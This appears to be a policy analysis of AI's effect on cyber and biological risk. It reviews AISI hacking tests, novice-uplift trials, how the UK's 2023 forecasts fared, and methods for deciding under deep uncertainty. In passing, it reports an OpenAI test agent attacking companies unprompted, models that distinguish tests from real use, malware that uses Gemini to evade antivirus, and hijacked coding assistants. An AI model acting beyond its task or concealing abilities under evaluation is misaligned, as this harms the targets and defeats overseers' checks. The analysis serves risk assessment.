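| Zero Energy | Hardened, no human or AI responders | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | Hardened, no human or AI responders | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| Zero Energy | Hardened, no human or AI responders | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs |

The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones is too small to show which model is better. If they were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in a row are stronger evidence of a high success rate, because a model whose true rate was below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of achieving them.

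Unreliable agents rarely finish long attacks, which helps to explain why completions appeared so suddenly. If each of 32 steps works 90% of the time, independently, and the agent cannot retry, it will finish only about 3% of its attempts. If each step works 98.4% of the time, it will finish 60%, the rate Mythos Preview reached. Real agents can retry, so these figures are not estimates of their reliability. But they show how a steady improvement on single steps can look like a new ability when someone counts only complete attacks.

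The Zero Energy cybersecurity test took five months to build, and AISI had expected it to stay hard for some time. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Engadget) reports a prediction that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to solve it, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts the cost of the fastest run at about $50.

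The test covers only part of an attack, though. The network had no security team, and a configuration mistake gave the models a head start. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the systems lacked software updates from September onwards, and although the computers ran automatic protection software, AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects passwords because it did not work properly in the simulation. In a statement quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI said that a real attacker would also have to get in from outside, avoid or outpace the defenders, and deal with the developer's safeguards, which were off in the test.

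Some of the limits may instead mean that the results understate what the agent can do. According to RFJ, AISI regards the results as a minimum and thinks that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could improve them.

AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the test is not direct evidence about novices. But the agents received only an objective, which anyone could have given them. This suggests that the model supplied practically all of the skill for the part of an intrusion that Zero Energy covers. A novice with the same model, the same starting position and no defenders should have got the same result as an expert who gave the model the same objective.

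OpenAI uses a similar idea in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding when a model is dangerous. One way for a model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at its launch in November 2026, and Constantin reports that AISI thought its own test results supported the rating for both Astra models. AISI's agreement makes the rating more credible, because OpenAI was assessing its own product. But both relied on tests of the models, without a record of real attackers using them this way.

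Novices lack this ability mainly because they lack access to the models that provide it. The public versions of the Astra models have safeguards against such use. Models that anyone can download have trailed the leading ones by four to six months, according to AISI findings cited by the NCSC. If the same gap holds, a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra could be freely available between March and May 2027. An attacker would still need to rent enough computing power to run it, choose a victim and find a way to profit from the break-in. None of these steps requires much knowledge of computer security, though laundering a ransom requires other skills.

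Events have challenged the forecasts that humans would stay involved in attacks, but have not clearly refuted them. People directed GTG-1002 and aimed Artex at its targets. Zero Energy did not include initial access or defenders, so it was not an end-to-end attack. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the hardest to reconcile with the forecasts because no human attacker directed it, although it began inside a test that OpenAI was running.

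There is strong evidence that AI saves skilled hackers time, and most documented campaigns with a known author used it that way. There is also good evidence that the best models can replace expert skill inside an undefended network. The evidence is weakest that people have used this ability to commit crimes they could not have committed otherwise. The FBI believes this is happening, and the ransomware seller of 2025 is a plausible early example, but no public case yet documents both an attacker's lack of skill and a successful advanced attack. The FBI is probably right about simple attacks on neglected systems, because the tools are free and automate most of the work.

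### Novices in a laboratory

Unlike a computer intrusion, a biological weapon has to be made by hand. A model can explain a procedure, but it cannot detect a problem with a culture unless the user knows to show it, and it cannot supply manual skill. It would take an experiment to find out whether advice can make up for a lack of practice.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group could use language models, while the other had ordinary internet resources. Both groups attempted a set of laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The main outcome was how many people completed the whole sequence.

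In the trial, four of the 77 people with a model succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without one (6.6%). If one more person in the model group had succeeded, the rates would have been almost equal.

The trial had too few successes to detect even a large effect reliably. A rough 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from about nine percentage points in favour of the internet group to six points in favour of the model group. A six-point advantage for the model group would mean that models nearly double the completion rate. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%.

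Single tasks provide more information than the whole sequence because more people succeed at them. The team pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that a person with AI was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could make a novice about a quarter less likely to succeed, perhaps by giving confident but wrong advice, or more than two and a half times as likely.

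Values near the middle of the interval are more plausible than those near its ends. If the uncertainty is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly an 85% probability that AI helped at all and a 13% probability that it more than doubled the chance of success. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit. But the team chose this analysis after seeing the data, which makes it less trustworthy than one planned in advance.

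The estimate per task and the result for the whole sequence may look inconsistent. In an invented sequence of three tasks, each with a 40% chance of success, about 6% of people finish all three. Multiplying each chance by 1.4 raises that to nearly 18%, so 13 or 14 people out of 77 would finish instead of four. No such rise occurred, perhaps by chance, or perhaps because the models helped with the easier tasks and not with the ones that stopped most people. The largest gap between the groups was in growing cells, a task that most people in both groups completed (69% of the model group and 55% of the internet group).

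People on both sides can therefore overstate what the trial shows. Sceptics who say that AI gave novices no help treat a failure to detect an effect as proof that none exists. Those who cite the figure of 1.4 as proof of uplift ignore its interval, which includes the possibility that AI had no effect or made novices less successful. The trial does count against the claim, common before it, that a mid-2025 model would turn most novices into competent virologists, since about 95% of the people who had one failed.

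The trial also measured only part of what an attacker would need. Participants worked in an equipped laboratory, so the trial did not test whether a novice could obtain the materials unnoticed or overcome the other obstacles to turning a laboratory product into a weapon. A real attacker might be more patient than a volunteer and try again after failing, but would have no one to ask about safety and a strong reason to hide.

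The other main limitation is that participants used models from mid-2025. The best models of late 2026 are much more capable in other fields, as AISI's hacking tests show. Those results can't simply be applied to biology, because a model can act in a simulated network without a person carrying out the work. Better models might remove most of the remaining obstacles for novices, or novices might still contaminate samples despite better advice. No one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with a 2026 model.

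Novices gain much more from AI on problems they can solve at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave people biology problems of this kind, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without models on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not making full use of them. AI could therefore supply knowledge in early 2026. Comparing this result with the laboratory trial suggests that manual skill is the tighter limit, though the two studies used different people, models and tasks.

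### Developers' thresholds for biological risk

AI companies have to decide how to protect a model before anyone can run a trial on it, so they set thresholds in advance and apply stricter safeguards when a model may have reached one. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model is "High" in biology if it gives a novice with some relevant background meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. This standard is easier to meet than the one in the laboratory trial, whose control group could use the internet of 2025.

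OpenAI first applied its High safeguards in July 2025, to an agent version of ChatGPT. It called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic had taken a similar step with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. Both companies were uncertain about what their models could do, and neither claimed to have found that novices could now build weapons.

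Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the technical report published with the models in June 2026, is more definite about skilled people. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Well-resourced groups already have laboratories and trained staff, so they can act on the advice they get. A state programme or a large terrorist organisation would work faster and perhaps avoid some dead ends, which is closer to amplifying an existing risk than to giving new people the ability to carry out attacks.

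A company's judgement of its own model is weaker evidence than an outside trial. The company has better access to the model than anyone else, but it also wants to release the product, and outsiders often cannot see the sensitive tests behind its judgement.

The evidence that AI increases what novices know about biology is much stronger than the evidence that it increases what they can make. A moderate benefit in the laboratory is somewhat more likely than none, but the only randomised laboratory result is compatible with either, and newer models had replaced the ones tested by the time it was published. The biology evidence leaves more room for a serious surprise than the hacking evidence does, because a government can count intrusions every month and revise its view, whereas the first clear sign that a novice has made a biological weapon could be an outbreak.

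## How the 2023 judgements turned out

Annex B, the UK's 2023 assessment of risks to 2025, rated it almost certain that AI would let less skilled people carry out attacks previously beyond their ability. Three years later, the evidence for this is still incomplete. Several of its other forecasts are easier to check. The table shows how ten of them had turned out by their deadlines.

| Judgement | Likelihood phrase | Deadline | Outcome | Confidence in the verdict |
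|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones | None ("more likely") | "By 2025" in the summary, 18 months in the body | Held, if it means that most of the added harm was of familiar kinds | Moderate |
| The speed and scale of some threats increase sharply | None ("will") | By 2025 | Probably held, but "sharply" has no measure | Low |
| Less skilled attackers carry out previously unattainable attacks | Almost certainly | None | Probably held for simple attacks and sexual imagery | Moderate |
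| Criminals are "less likely" to create novel malware with AI | None | To 2025 | Held, with one awkward case | Moderate |
| AI fully automates computer hacking | Unlikely | By 2025 | Did not happen | High |
| Open models overtake the leading commercial ones | Highly unlikely | By 2025 | Did not happen | High |
| The pace of AI development slows | Unlikely | To 2025 | Did not happen | High |
| Synthetic media make up a large proportion of online content | None ("could") | By 2026 | About half of new English-language articles, unknown for images and video | High for articles, low overall |
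| Political risks become as significant as digital ones | None ("will") | To 2025 | Probably did not happen | Low |
| Threats emerge that nobody anticipated | Almost certainly | None | Happened, but could hardly have failed to | High |

Only the forecasts on automated hacking, open models and the pace of development include both a date and a phrase from the probability yardstick. In all three, the assessors doubted that something would happen, and it did not.

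### Open models and the pace of progress

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the end of 2024, it scored the open model DeepSeek-V3 at 132 and OpenAI's closed model o1 at 141. A year later, in a newer edition of the index, the open DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146 and the closed GPT-5.2 Pro scored 154. The editions use slightly different scales, so only the gaps are comparable. Both gaps are about eight points. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by three months on average.

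*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, estimates a wider gap, of four to six months on tests with published questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The difference may arise because models sometimes learn published questions in training, which makes them look more capable than they are. The same analysis finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. The forecast held even then. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, R1 did not catch up with the closed reasoning models on the one set of tasks its author examined.

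The lag between leading and open models offered little protection. If open models trail by three to ten months, a criminal who cannot get past the safeguards on a leading model can use a comparable open model without safeguards within a year.

Development did not slow down either. In the earlier edition of Epoch's index, scores rose about eight points from the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a year later. They then rose 20 points in less than 14 months, or nearly 18 a year, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 in August 2025. Starting from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 would make the early progress look slower still, because the newer edition scores it about four points above the June version. A point on the index does not correspond to any fixed amount of harm, but AISI's tests of hacking ability also showed faster improvement over this period.

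### Malware written with AI

A case would contradict the forecast about novel malware only if criminals were involved, they succeeded, and something about the case was novel. Most known cases from 2025 don't meet all three conditions.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) lists five families of malware with new AI features, three of which Google had seen in real operations. PROMPTFLUX, one of the two experimental families, prompts Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code so that antivirus software will not recognise it. One version requests a complete rewrite every hour. Its file names suggest that the developers were criminals after money, but they had disabled the part that updates the code, and the program could not yet break into anything. LameHug, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL, did work, and in June 2025 it became the first malware Google had seen querying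 a language model during a live operation, but its users were Russian state hackers.

The QUIETVAULT malware steals software developers' access tokens, then uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more secrets. Google saw it used in operations but did not say who was behind it. If they were criminals, they had succeeded with something new by the end of 2025. That would count against the forecast but not disprove it, because the forecast only called such success "less likely".

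Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) describes the malware of that name as the first documented case of truly advanced malware written almost entirely by AI, probably under the direction of one person. The developer had an AI coding assistant draw up a plan of about 30 weeks' work for three teams of programmers, with schedules, coding rules and tests, and then had it carry out the plan. The earliest document dates from 27 November 2025, and by 4 December the malware was running and had more than 88,000 lines of code. Check Point's researchers gave the leaked plans to a model and got code that resembled the original, which makes their account more credible. The samples they found in December looked like unfinished builds rather than a widely used tool, so the case shows what one capable developer could build by the end of 2025 but is not evidence of how criminals had used it.

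Check Point learned how VoidLink was made only because the developer left files exposed on a server. More careful developers may have used the same methods without anyone noticing. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* describes a similar pattern on criminal forums in early 2026, where most visible activity was unsophisticated but the most capable people left the fewest traces.

Before VoidLink, the firm had linked AI-generated malware mainly to inexperienced groups such as FunkSec, or to copies of what open-source tools could already do. That fits both of Annex B's forecasts, since beginners were getting help and what they produced was not very new. It was often not very effective either. *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 malware samples linked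 to AI and found that only 12 (3%) had reached computers in real use. Without the same figure for ordinary malware, it is hard to tell whether AI made the samples any less successful.

### Half of new articles

The forecast about synthetic media is easiest to check for text. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* estimates that 36% of new English-language articles were written mostly by AI a year after ChatGPT's launch, and 48% after two years. The share has since levelled off, at 50.9% in the last quarter of 2025 and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026. Annex B came out at roughly the time of the 36% estimate, so a "large proportion" of new articles may already have been synthetic when the assessors said this could happen by 2026.

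Graphite, a marketing agency, took a random sample of 55,400 articles from a public archive of the web and ran each through three programs that detect AI writing. It measured how often the programs wrongly flag human work by testing them on articles published before ChatGPT existed, and how often they miss AI work by testing them on 6,000 articles written by three models. Both error rates averaged below 2%, too low to change the estimate by more than about a percentage point. Graphite did not test AI drafts that a person had then rewritten, which are harder to detect.

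The estimate also leaves out most of what people see online, including videos, images and social media posts, though the assessors were thinking at least partly of deepfakes. It does not measure readership either. In a separate study, Graphite found that AI-written articles largely do not appear in Google or ChatGPT results, so they probably add little to the loss of trust that worried the assessors.

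Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) cites a 2022 Europol report which estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. That estimate was far too high for articles. Annex B looks better mainly because its wording, "could" and "a large proportion", is much easier to satisfy. But a number, even with a wide margin of error, would have been more useful to a moderator planning for 2026.

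### Dates and words that prevent a clean score

"By 2025" can mean by the start or the end of the year, and the 18-month period given in the body of Annex B ended in April 2025. LameHug appeared in June, Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 espionage campaign in September, and VoidLink's developer started work in November. These cases could count only if the deadline is the end of December. The verdict on automated hacking is the same with any of these deadlines, because people still chose GTG-1002's targets and made its main decisions. The verdict on novel malware is less certain with the December deadline.

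Waiting longer would not settle the headline judgement, because there is no test for whether a risk is "wholly new". Even prompt injection, a new method, is a doubtful example of a wholly new risk, because Annex B described it in 2023, so the risk existed before the forecast period began. The verdict in the table therefore relies on the looser reading given there. The crimes and elections of 2024 and 2025 are consistent with the headline judgement on that reading, though nobody has added up the harms.

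The comparison of political and digital risks also depends on how different harms are weighed. Reviews of the 2024 elections found no large effect from AI, while fraud and hacking caused measurable financial losses. Political risks had therefore more likely than not failed to catch up with digital ones. But financial losses do not include lost trust, and someone who gives it enough weight could reach the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.

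The forecast of unanticipated threats has a different weakness. It is untestable as written, because over any long period something will surprise somebody. Flattering chatbots, for instance, harmed some users in a way that Narayanan and Kapoor said most observers had not expected. The assessors could have made the forecast testable by listing every threat they had considered and estimating the chance that a harm outside the list would, say, kill ten people or cost £100 million by a given date.

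### Scoring a probability

Even a clear outcome cannot show by itself whether a probability was right. Forecasters are usually graded with the Brier score,

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the probability they gave and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and anyone can get 0.25 on every question by always answering 50%.

If "unlikely" means a 30% chance, the forecast on automated hacking scores 0.09, because hacking was not fully automated. If it had been, the forecast would have scored worse, at 0.49. That alone would not have shown the assessors were wrong, since events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten.

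A single score can even favour the worse forecaster. Suppose the true chance of an event was 30% and a rival had said 5%. If the event doesn't happen, the rival scores 0.0025 and seems to be the better forecaster. Over many such questions, however, the rival would average about 0.27, which is worse than the 0.21 for someone who said 30%.

The three forecasts with a yardstick phrase, a date and a clear outcome have an average score of 0.07, using the middle of each band. That is a good score, but it is weak evidence of the assessors' judgement. If their probabilities were exactly right and the events were independent, there would be about a 42% chance that none of the three would happen. If the true chance of each was only 5%, that would rise to 86%. The result is compatible with both, so it doesn't show whether the assessors were suitably cautious or too cautious.

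Adding the forecast about less skilled attackers makes the average depend on whether that forecast held, which is disputed. With the forecast scored at 97.5%, the middle of the "almost certain" band, the average for the four falls to 0.05 if it held, which is a very good score. If it did not, the average rises to 0.29, which is worse than the score for answering 50% every time.

Judging how accurate analysts' probabilities are takes more forecasts than a six-page assessment contains. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. Events generally happened about as often as the analysts' probabilities implied, and when the analysts erred, they were mostly too cautious.

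### What readers take the phrases to mean

All these scores assume that the assessors used each phrase as the yardstick defines it. Analysts have not always agreed on what such phrases mean. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. He recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the colleagues who had approved the wording gave him figures ranging from 20% to 80%.

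The yardstick is meant to prevent this, but readers do not reliably apply a scale printed elsewhere. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested a similar scale, used by the UN's climate panel, on people in 24 countries. Readers tended to place the phrases closer to 50% than the panel intended, but interpreted them more accurately when the numbers accompanied the words. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2019) tried several ways of presenting the American intelligence scale to 924 people. The only one that made a substantial difference was printing the numbers in brackets beside each phrase. On average, 66% of interpretations then matched the official meaning, compared with 32% when readers had no guide.

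The UK government put the yardstick showing what probability each term stood for in a figure at the end of Annex B, and gave no numbers in the text. Some ministers and officials who read that full automation of hacking was "unlikely" probably took it to mean a one in ten chance, when the assessors meant about three in ten. If it had happened, those readers would have had good reason to feel misled, even though the forecast would have been reasonable.

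### The same judgements in December 2026

Of the 2023 forecasts, the one on automated hacking is now the poorest guide, even if it was right for its own period. On 16 November 2026 Google reported that it had found a program called exploit_agent on an exposed server. When a software company releases a security update, the program compares the code before and after, identifies the flaw the update repairs, writes an attack on that flaw and launches it against sites that have not yet installed the update. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that this was the first time Google had seen attackers automate both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws without human involvement. Evidence on the server suggested that the attackers were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

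According to Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks*, Google's report distinguishes these automated stages from fully autonomous attacks and does not claim that the latter now occur. Even so, the report, AISI's tests and the break-in at Hugging Face together make "unlikely" look too low for any forecast that starts now.

The malware forecast is also out of date. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) describes a criminal group that used AI to write an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The attack bypassed the second step of a login, and the group planned to use it widely, though mistakes in setting it up probably interfered. This was an exploit, not malware in the narrow sense, but in 2023 the assessors had described AI's use in finding flaws as much less mature than its use in phishing.

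The forecast that generative AI would increase the speed and scale of threats is easier to defend now than it was at its deadline. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers becoming more productive at research, deception and writing malware in the last three months of 2025. By May 2026, the group was describing a shift from early experiments to use on an "industrial" scale. The sharp increase may have come a year later than the assessors expected.

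Open models still trail closed ones. The gap in general ability has been about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in hacking ability, which matters more for the forecasts about attackers, at six to seven months. Progress has also continued. The index rose by about nine points between August 2025 and April 2026, a rate of about 13 points a year, which is slower than in the preceding year but faster than in 2023–24.

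Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, still thinks AI mostly amplifies existing risks. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, he says that attackers are mainly going after known, unfixed problems "with much greater speed and scale". But the same Google report describes suspected North Korean hackers who altered the settings of an AI coding assistant inside companies they had broken into, so that it downloaded a back door whenever a programmer started it. And in July an AI system attacked a company without anyone intending it to. The 2023 headline still holds as a claim about where most of the harm comes from, but it is no longer very informative as a literal comparison of two probabilities, because AI has now amplified old risks and also produced at least one risk from a new source.

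## How to act on such judgements under deep uncertainty

Most of the money should not necessarily go on familiar defences, even if most of the extra harm from AI comes from familiar crimes and accidents. The judgement that AI is "more likely to amplify" existing risks than to create new ones compares only probabilities. A minister dividing a budget also needs to know how bad each outcome would be and how much difference the money would make.

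### A likely small harm against an unlikely large one

In an invented example, there is a 90% chance that AI only amplifies existing risks, which does 10 units of harm, and a 10% chance that it creates a new risk, which does 1,000. The contributions to expected harm are

$$0.9 \times 10 = 9 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.1 \times 1{,}000 = 100$$

so the less likely outcome contributes 11 times as much. If $p$ is the probability of the new risk, the contributions are equal when $10(1-p) = 1{,}000p$, which makes $p$ about 1%. On the probability yardstick, "remote chance" covers everything up to 5%. An analyst could call the new risk a remote chance and still leave the minister unable to tell which contribution was larger.

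The answer depends heavily on the harm figures. If the new risk did only 50 units of harm, the contributions would be equal at about 17%, and at 10%, amplification would contribute more. The larger contribution also does not always justify the larger budget. If £10 million could remove either a third of the familiar harm or 1% of the new harm, the first option would prevent three units of expected harm and the second only one.

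Critics object that anyone can determine the result of such a sum by inventing a large enough harm. A one-in-a-million chance of a billion units of harm adds 1,000 to the total, about nine times as much as everything else in the example combined, and no amount of experience can refute a probability that small.

One reply is that people who make up a harm usually cannot name anything that would reduce it, and a minister can only spend money on measures that exist. If they do name a measure, someone can just as easily invent an enormous harm that the measure might cause, such as delaying a cure for a deadly disease. Larger claims should also need more evidence, so the probability should usually fall as the claimed harm grows, though it may not fall fast enough to offset the larger harm.

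Governments can also ignore probabilities below a fixed level. An official document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) lists what appear to be grounds for leaving a risk out of the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's internal ranking of dangers to the country. One is that the scenario has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next one or two years. (The document also writes this as 0.00001%, which is 1 in 10 million.) A cutoff excludes invented harms, but it can also exclude real ones. Twenty separate routes to the same disaster, each with a 1 in 200,000 chance, would all fall below the cutoff, although their combined chance is about 1 in 10,000.

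These replies are much weaker when the risk has a documented mechanism. OpenAI's agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack, so a minister cannot dismiss unintended harm from agents as hypothetical. But the case does not justify any particular estimate of how bad such harm could get.

### Where the probabilities run out

The 10% in the example is also hard to defend, because nobody knows how to calculate it. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight used "risk" for situations in which people can calculate the chances, either from the symmetry of a die or from records of many similar cases, as a fire insurer does. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to group with similar cases. People can still estimate the chances in those situations, but they cannot calculate how far to trust the estimate.

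In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation described a more severe condition, deep uncertainty. It exists when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the model that links actions to consequences, the probabilities to use in it, or how to value the possible outcomes. One expert's confident estimate does not remove deep uncertainty if other experts reject the reasoning behind it.

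Different parts of the AI question fit different conditions. A company with years of email logs can estimate how many phishing messages will get past its filters, which is close to Knight's idea of risk, although the logs become less reliable each time attackers get a better model. Accidents with AI agents fit Knight's idea of uncertainty because there are only a few public examples, investigators found them in different ways, and developers keep changing the models. The uncertainty about a permanent loss of control is deep because experts disagree about the mechanism as well as the probability. The uncertainty about how fakes affect public trust is also deep, partly because people disagree about how much lost trust is worth in money.

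Some theorists reject Knight's distinction. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if they had a probability for every outcome. So a minister who spends nothing on a new risk has in effect either given it a low probability or decided that nothing would help. Making that judgement explicit is useful, but the fact that the minister holds it gives other people no reason to share it, and a slightly different number might have led to a different budget.

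At the other extreme, the Government Office for Science states in its 2026 scenarios that collecting more data or calculating probabilities cannot resolve uncertainty. That is too strong for many questions about AI. A larger laboratory trial, for instance, would narrow the estimate of how much AI helps novices. But more data will not give a reliable probability for an event with no precedent.

### Choosing the option with the smallest regret

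A decision-maker can also compare options without using probabilities. In this example, again with invented figures, a government chooses between three options. Each cost includes the spending and the harm that still happens.

| Option | Cost if AI only amplifies | Cost if a new risk appears | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known defences only | 10 | 100 | 70 |
| Preparation for new risks only | 40 | 30 | 30 |
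| A mixture | 18 | 45 | 15 |

Regret is the difference between what an option costs and what the cheapest option would have cost in the same circumstances. If a new risk appears, a government with only known defences pays 100 when it could have paid 30, so its regret is 70. If AI only amplifies existing risks, a government that prepared solely for new ones pays 40 instead of 10, so its regret is 30. The mixture's regrets in these two cases are 8 and 15. Under the minimax-regret rule, the government chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is the mixture.

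If the new risk has probability $p$, the expected costs are $10 + 90p$ for known defences, $40 - 10p$ for preparation and $18 + 27p$ for the mixture. Known defences have the lowest expected cost when $p$ is below 12.7%, the mixture from there to 59.5%, and preparation above that. Two officials who put the probability at 15% and 55% can therefore agree on the mixture without settling their disagreement. But 12.7% falls within the yardstick's band for "highly unlikely" (10% to 20%), so officials given only that phrase could not tell whether the mixture is better than known defences.

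Different figures would change the result. If known defences worked fairly well against the new risk and the cost was 40 instead of 100, their largest regret would be 10 and they would be the best choice. If the mixture worked badly and cost 65, its regret would be 35 and preparation would be the best choice. The mixture could easily work badly, since a half-funded team that monitors agents only in office hours may cost half as much as a full one and catch very little.

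The rule also has the odd property that adding an option officials reject can change which of the others they choose. Suppose they add a ban on advanced AI that costs 60 if AI only amplifies existing risks and 5 if a new risk would otherwise appear. The ban's largest regret is 50, so they do not choose it. But it lowers the best possible cost in the new-risk case to 5. This raises the mixture's largest regret to 40, while preparation's stays at 30, so preparation now beats the mixture. Officials could therefore influence the outcome by choosing which options to list.

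### Robust decision making

Lempert and his colleagues developed robust decision making for cases where every figure in such a table may be wrong. Analysts start with an option and look for the assumptions under which it fails, instead of agreeing on the best estimates and then looking for the best option.

They first agree with the decision-makers on goals, options and the main unknowns. With the same three options, the goal might be to keep the expected cost at 40 or less. The two unknowns are the probability of the new risk and the extra harm it does to a country with only known defences, which was 90 in the example above. The mixture let through 27 of those 90 units, so we assume it always lets through 30%.

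Analysts then calculate each option's cost under many combinations of assumptions. The table gives the mixture's expected cost under nine combinations, which are enough to show the method.

| Probability of the new risk | Extra harm of 30 | Extra harm of 90 | Extra harm of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 19 | 32 |
| 20% | 20 | 23 | 72 |
| 50% | 23 | 32 | 153 |

The mixture meets the goal in seven of the nine cases, and known defences meet it in five. Full preparation, if its costs stay the same, meets it in all nine, but it always costs at least 35. In the mildest case, it costs more than three times as much as known defences.

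Next, analysts look for what the failures have in common. The mixture goes over the limit only when the extra harm is 900 and the new risk is more than about 8% likely. Decision-makers who could not agree on a forecast can now discuss the narrower question of whether a new risk that severe is more than about 8% likely.

Finally, analysts try to fix the weakness and rerun the calculation. They might add an early warning that lets the government move from the mixture to full preparation before the worst harm occurs. If the warning is cheap and usually arrives in time, the revised option could cost little more than the mixture in mild cases and avoid most of the loss in severe ones.

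Real studies use computer models and thousands of combinations. The US Bureau of Reclamation used the method in its 2012 study of water supply in the Colorado River basin, where engineers had detailed models of the river. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI agents, criminals and defenders will affect one another. Choosing the range of harms to test also relies on judgements about probability that nobody has defended. If an analyst added a column for an extra harm of 9,000, full preparation would look much better, even if nobody had shown that such a harm was plausible. The method is therefore better for finding which assumptions affect the decision than for showing which are true.

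### Plans that change with the evidence

An adaptive plan needs a first set of measures, a list of the assumptions behind them, and indicators that would show when an assumption is failing. Officials set a trigger level for each indicator and decide in advance what they will do when it is reached. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which protects London from flooding, works this way. The Environment Agency monitors sea level and other conditions, and can bring forward or delay large works such as replacing the Thames Barrier.

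AI developers also use triggers, promising stricter safeguards once a model reaches a given level of ability. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. Most of these commitments are voluntary, so a company can rewrite a trigger that becomes inconvenient.

A trigger has to leave enough time to act. Suppose hospitals need 12 months to replace their most vulnerable computers, and freely available models reach a dangerous level of hacking ability five months after the leading ones. Work would then have to start seven months before the leading models reach that level. If the length of task they can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, the trigger should be set at about 36% of the dangerous task length. It should probably be lower, because two models soon did much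 better than AISI's estimate implied.

Incidents are good triggers for action on hacking. For biological weapons, where the first incident could be a catastrophe, officials have to rely on tests of what models can do. But Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability and fail to trigger action. Using outside evaluators, several kinds of test and monitoring after release makes this less likely but costs more.

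Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting and waiting the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence leave people exposed in the meantime. The regret example shows what evidence might be worth. If the new risk has a probability of 30%, the mixture is the best choice, with an expected cost of 26.1. A government that could first learn whether the risk would appear would choose known defences or preparation accordingly, and its expected cost would be

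$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 30 = 16$$

Perfect knowledge is therefore worth about 10 units. If waiting for it would cause more harm than that, the government should act now. A real study is worth less than perfect knowledge, so the case for waiting is usually even weaker.

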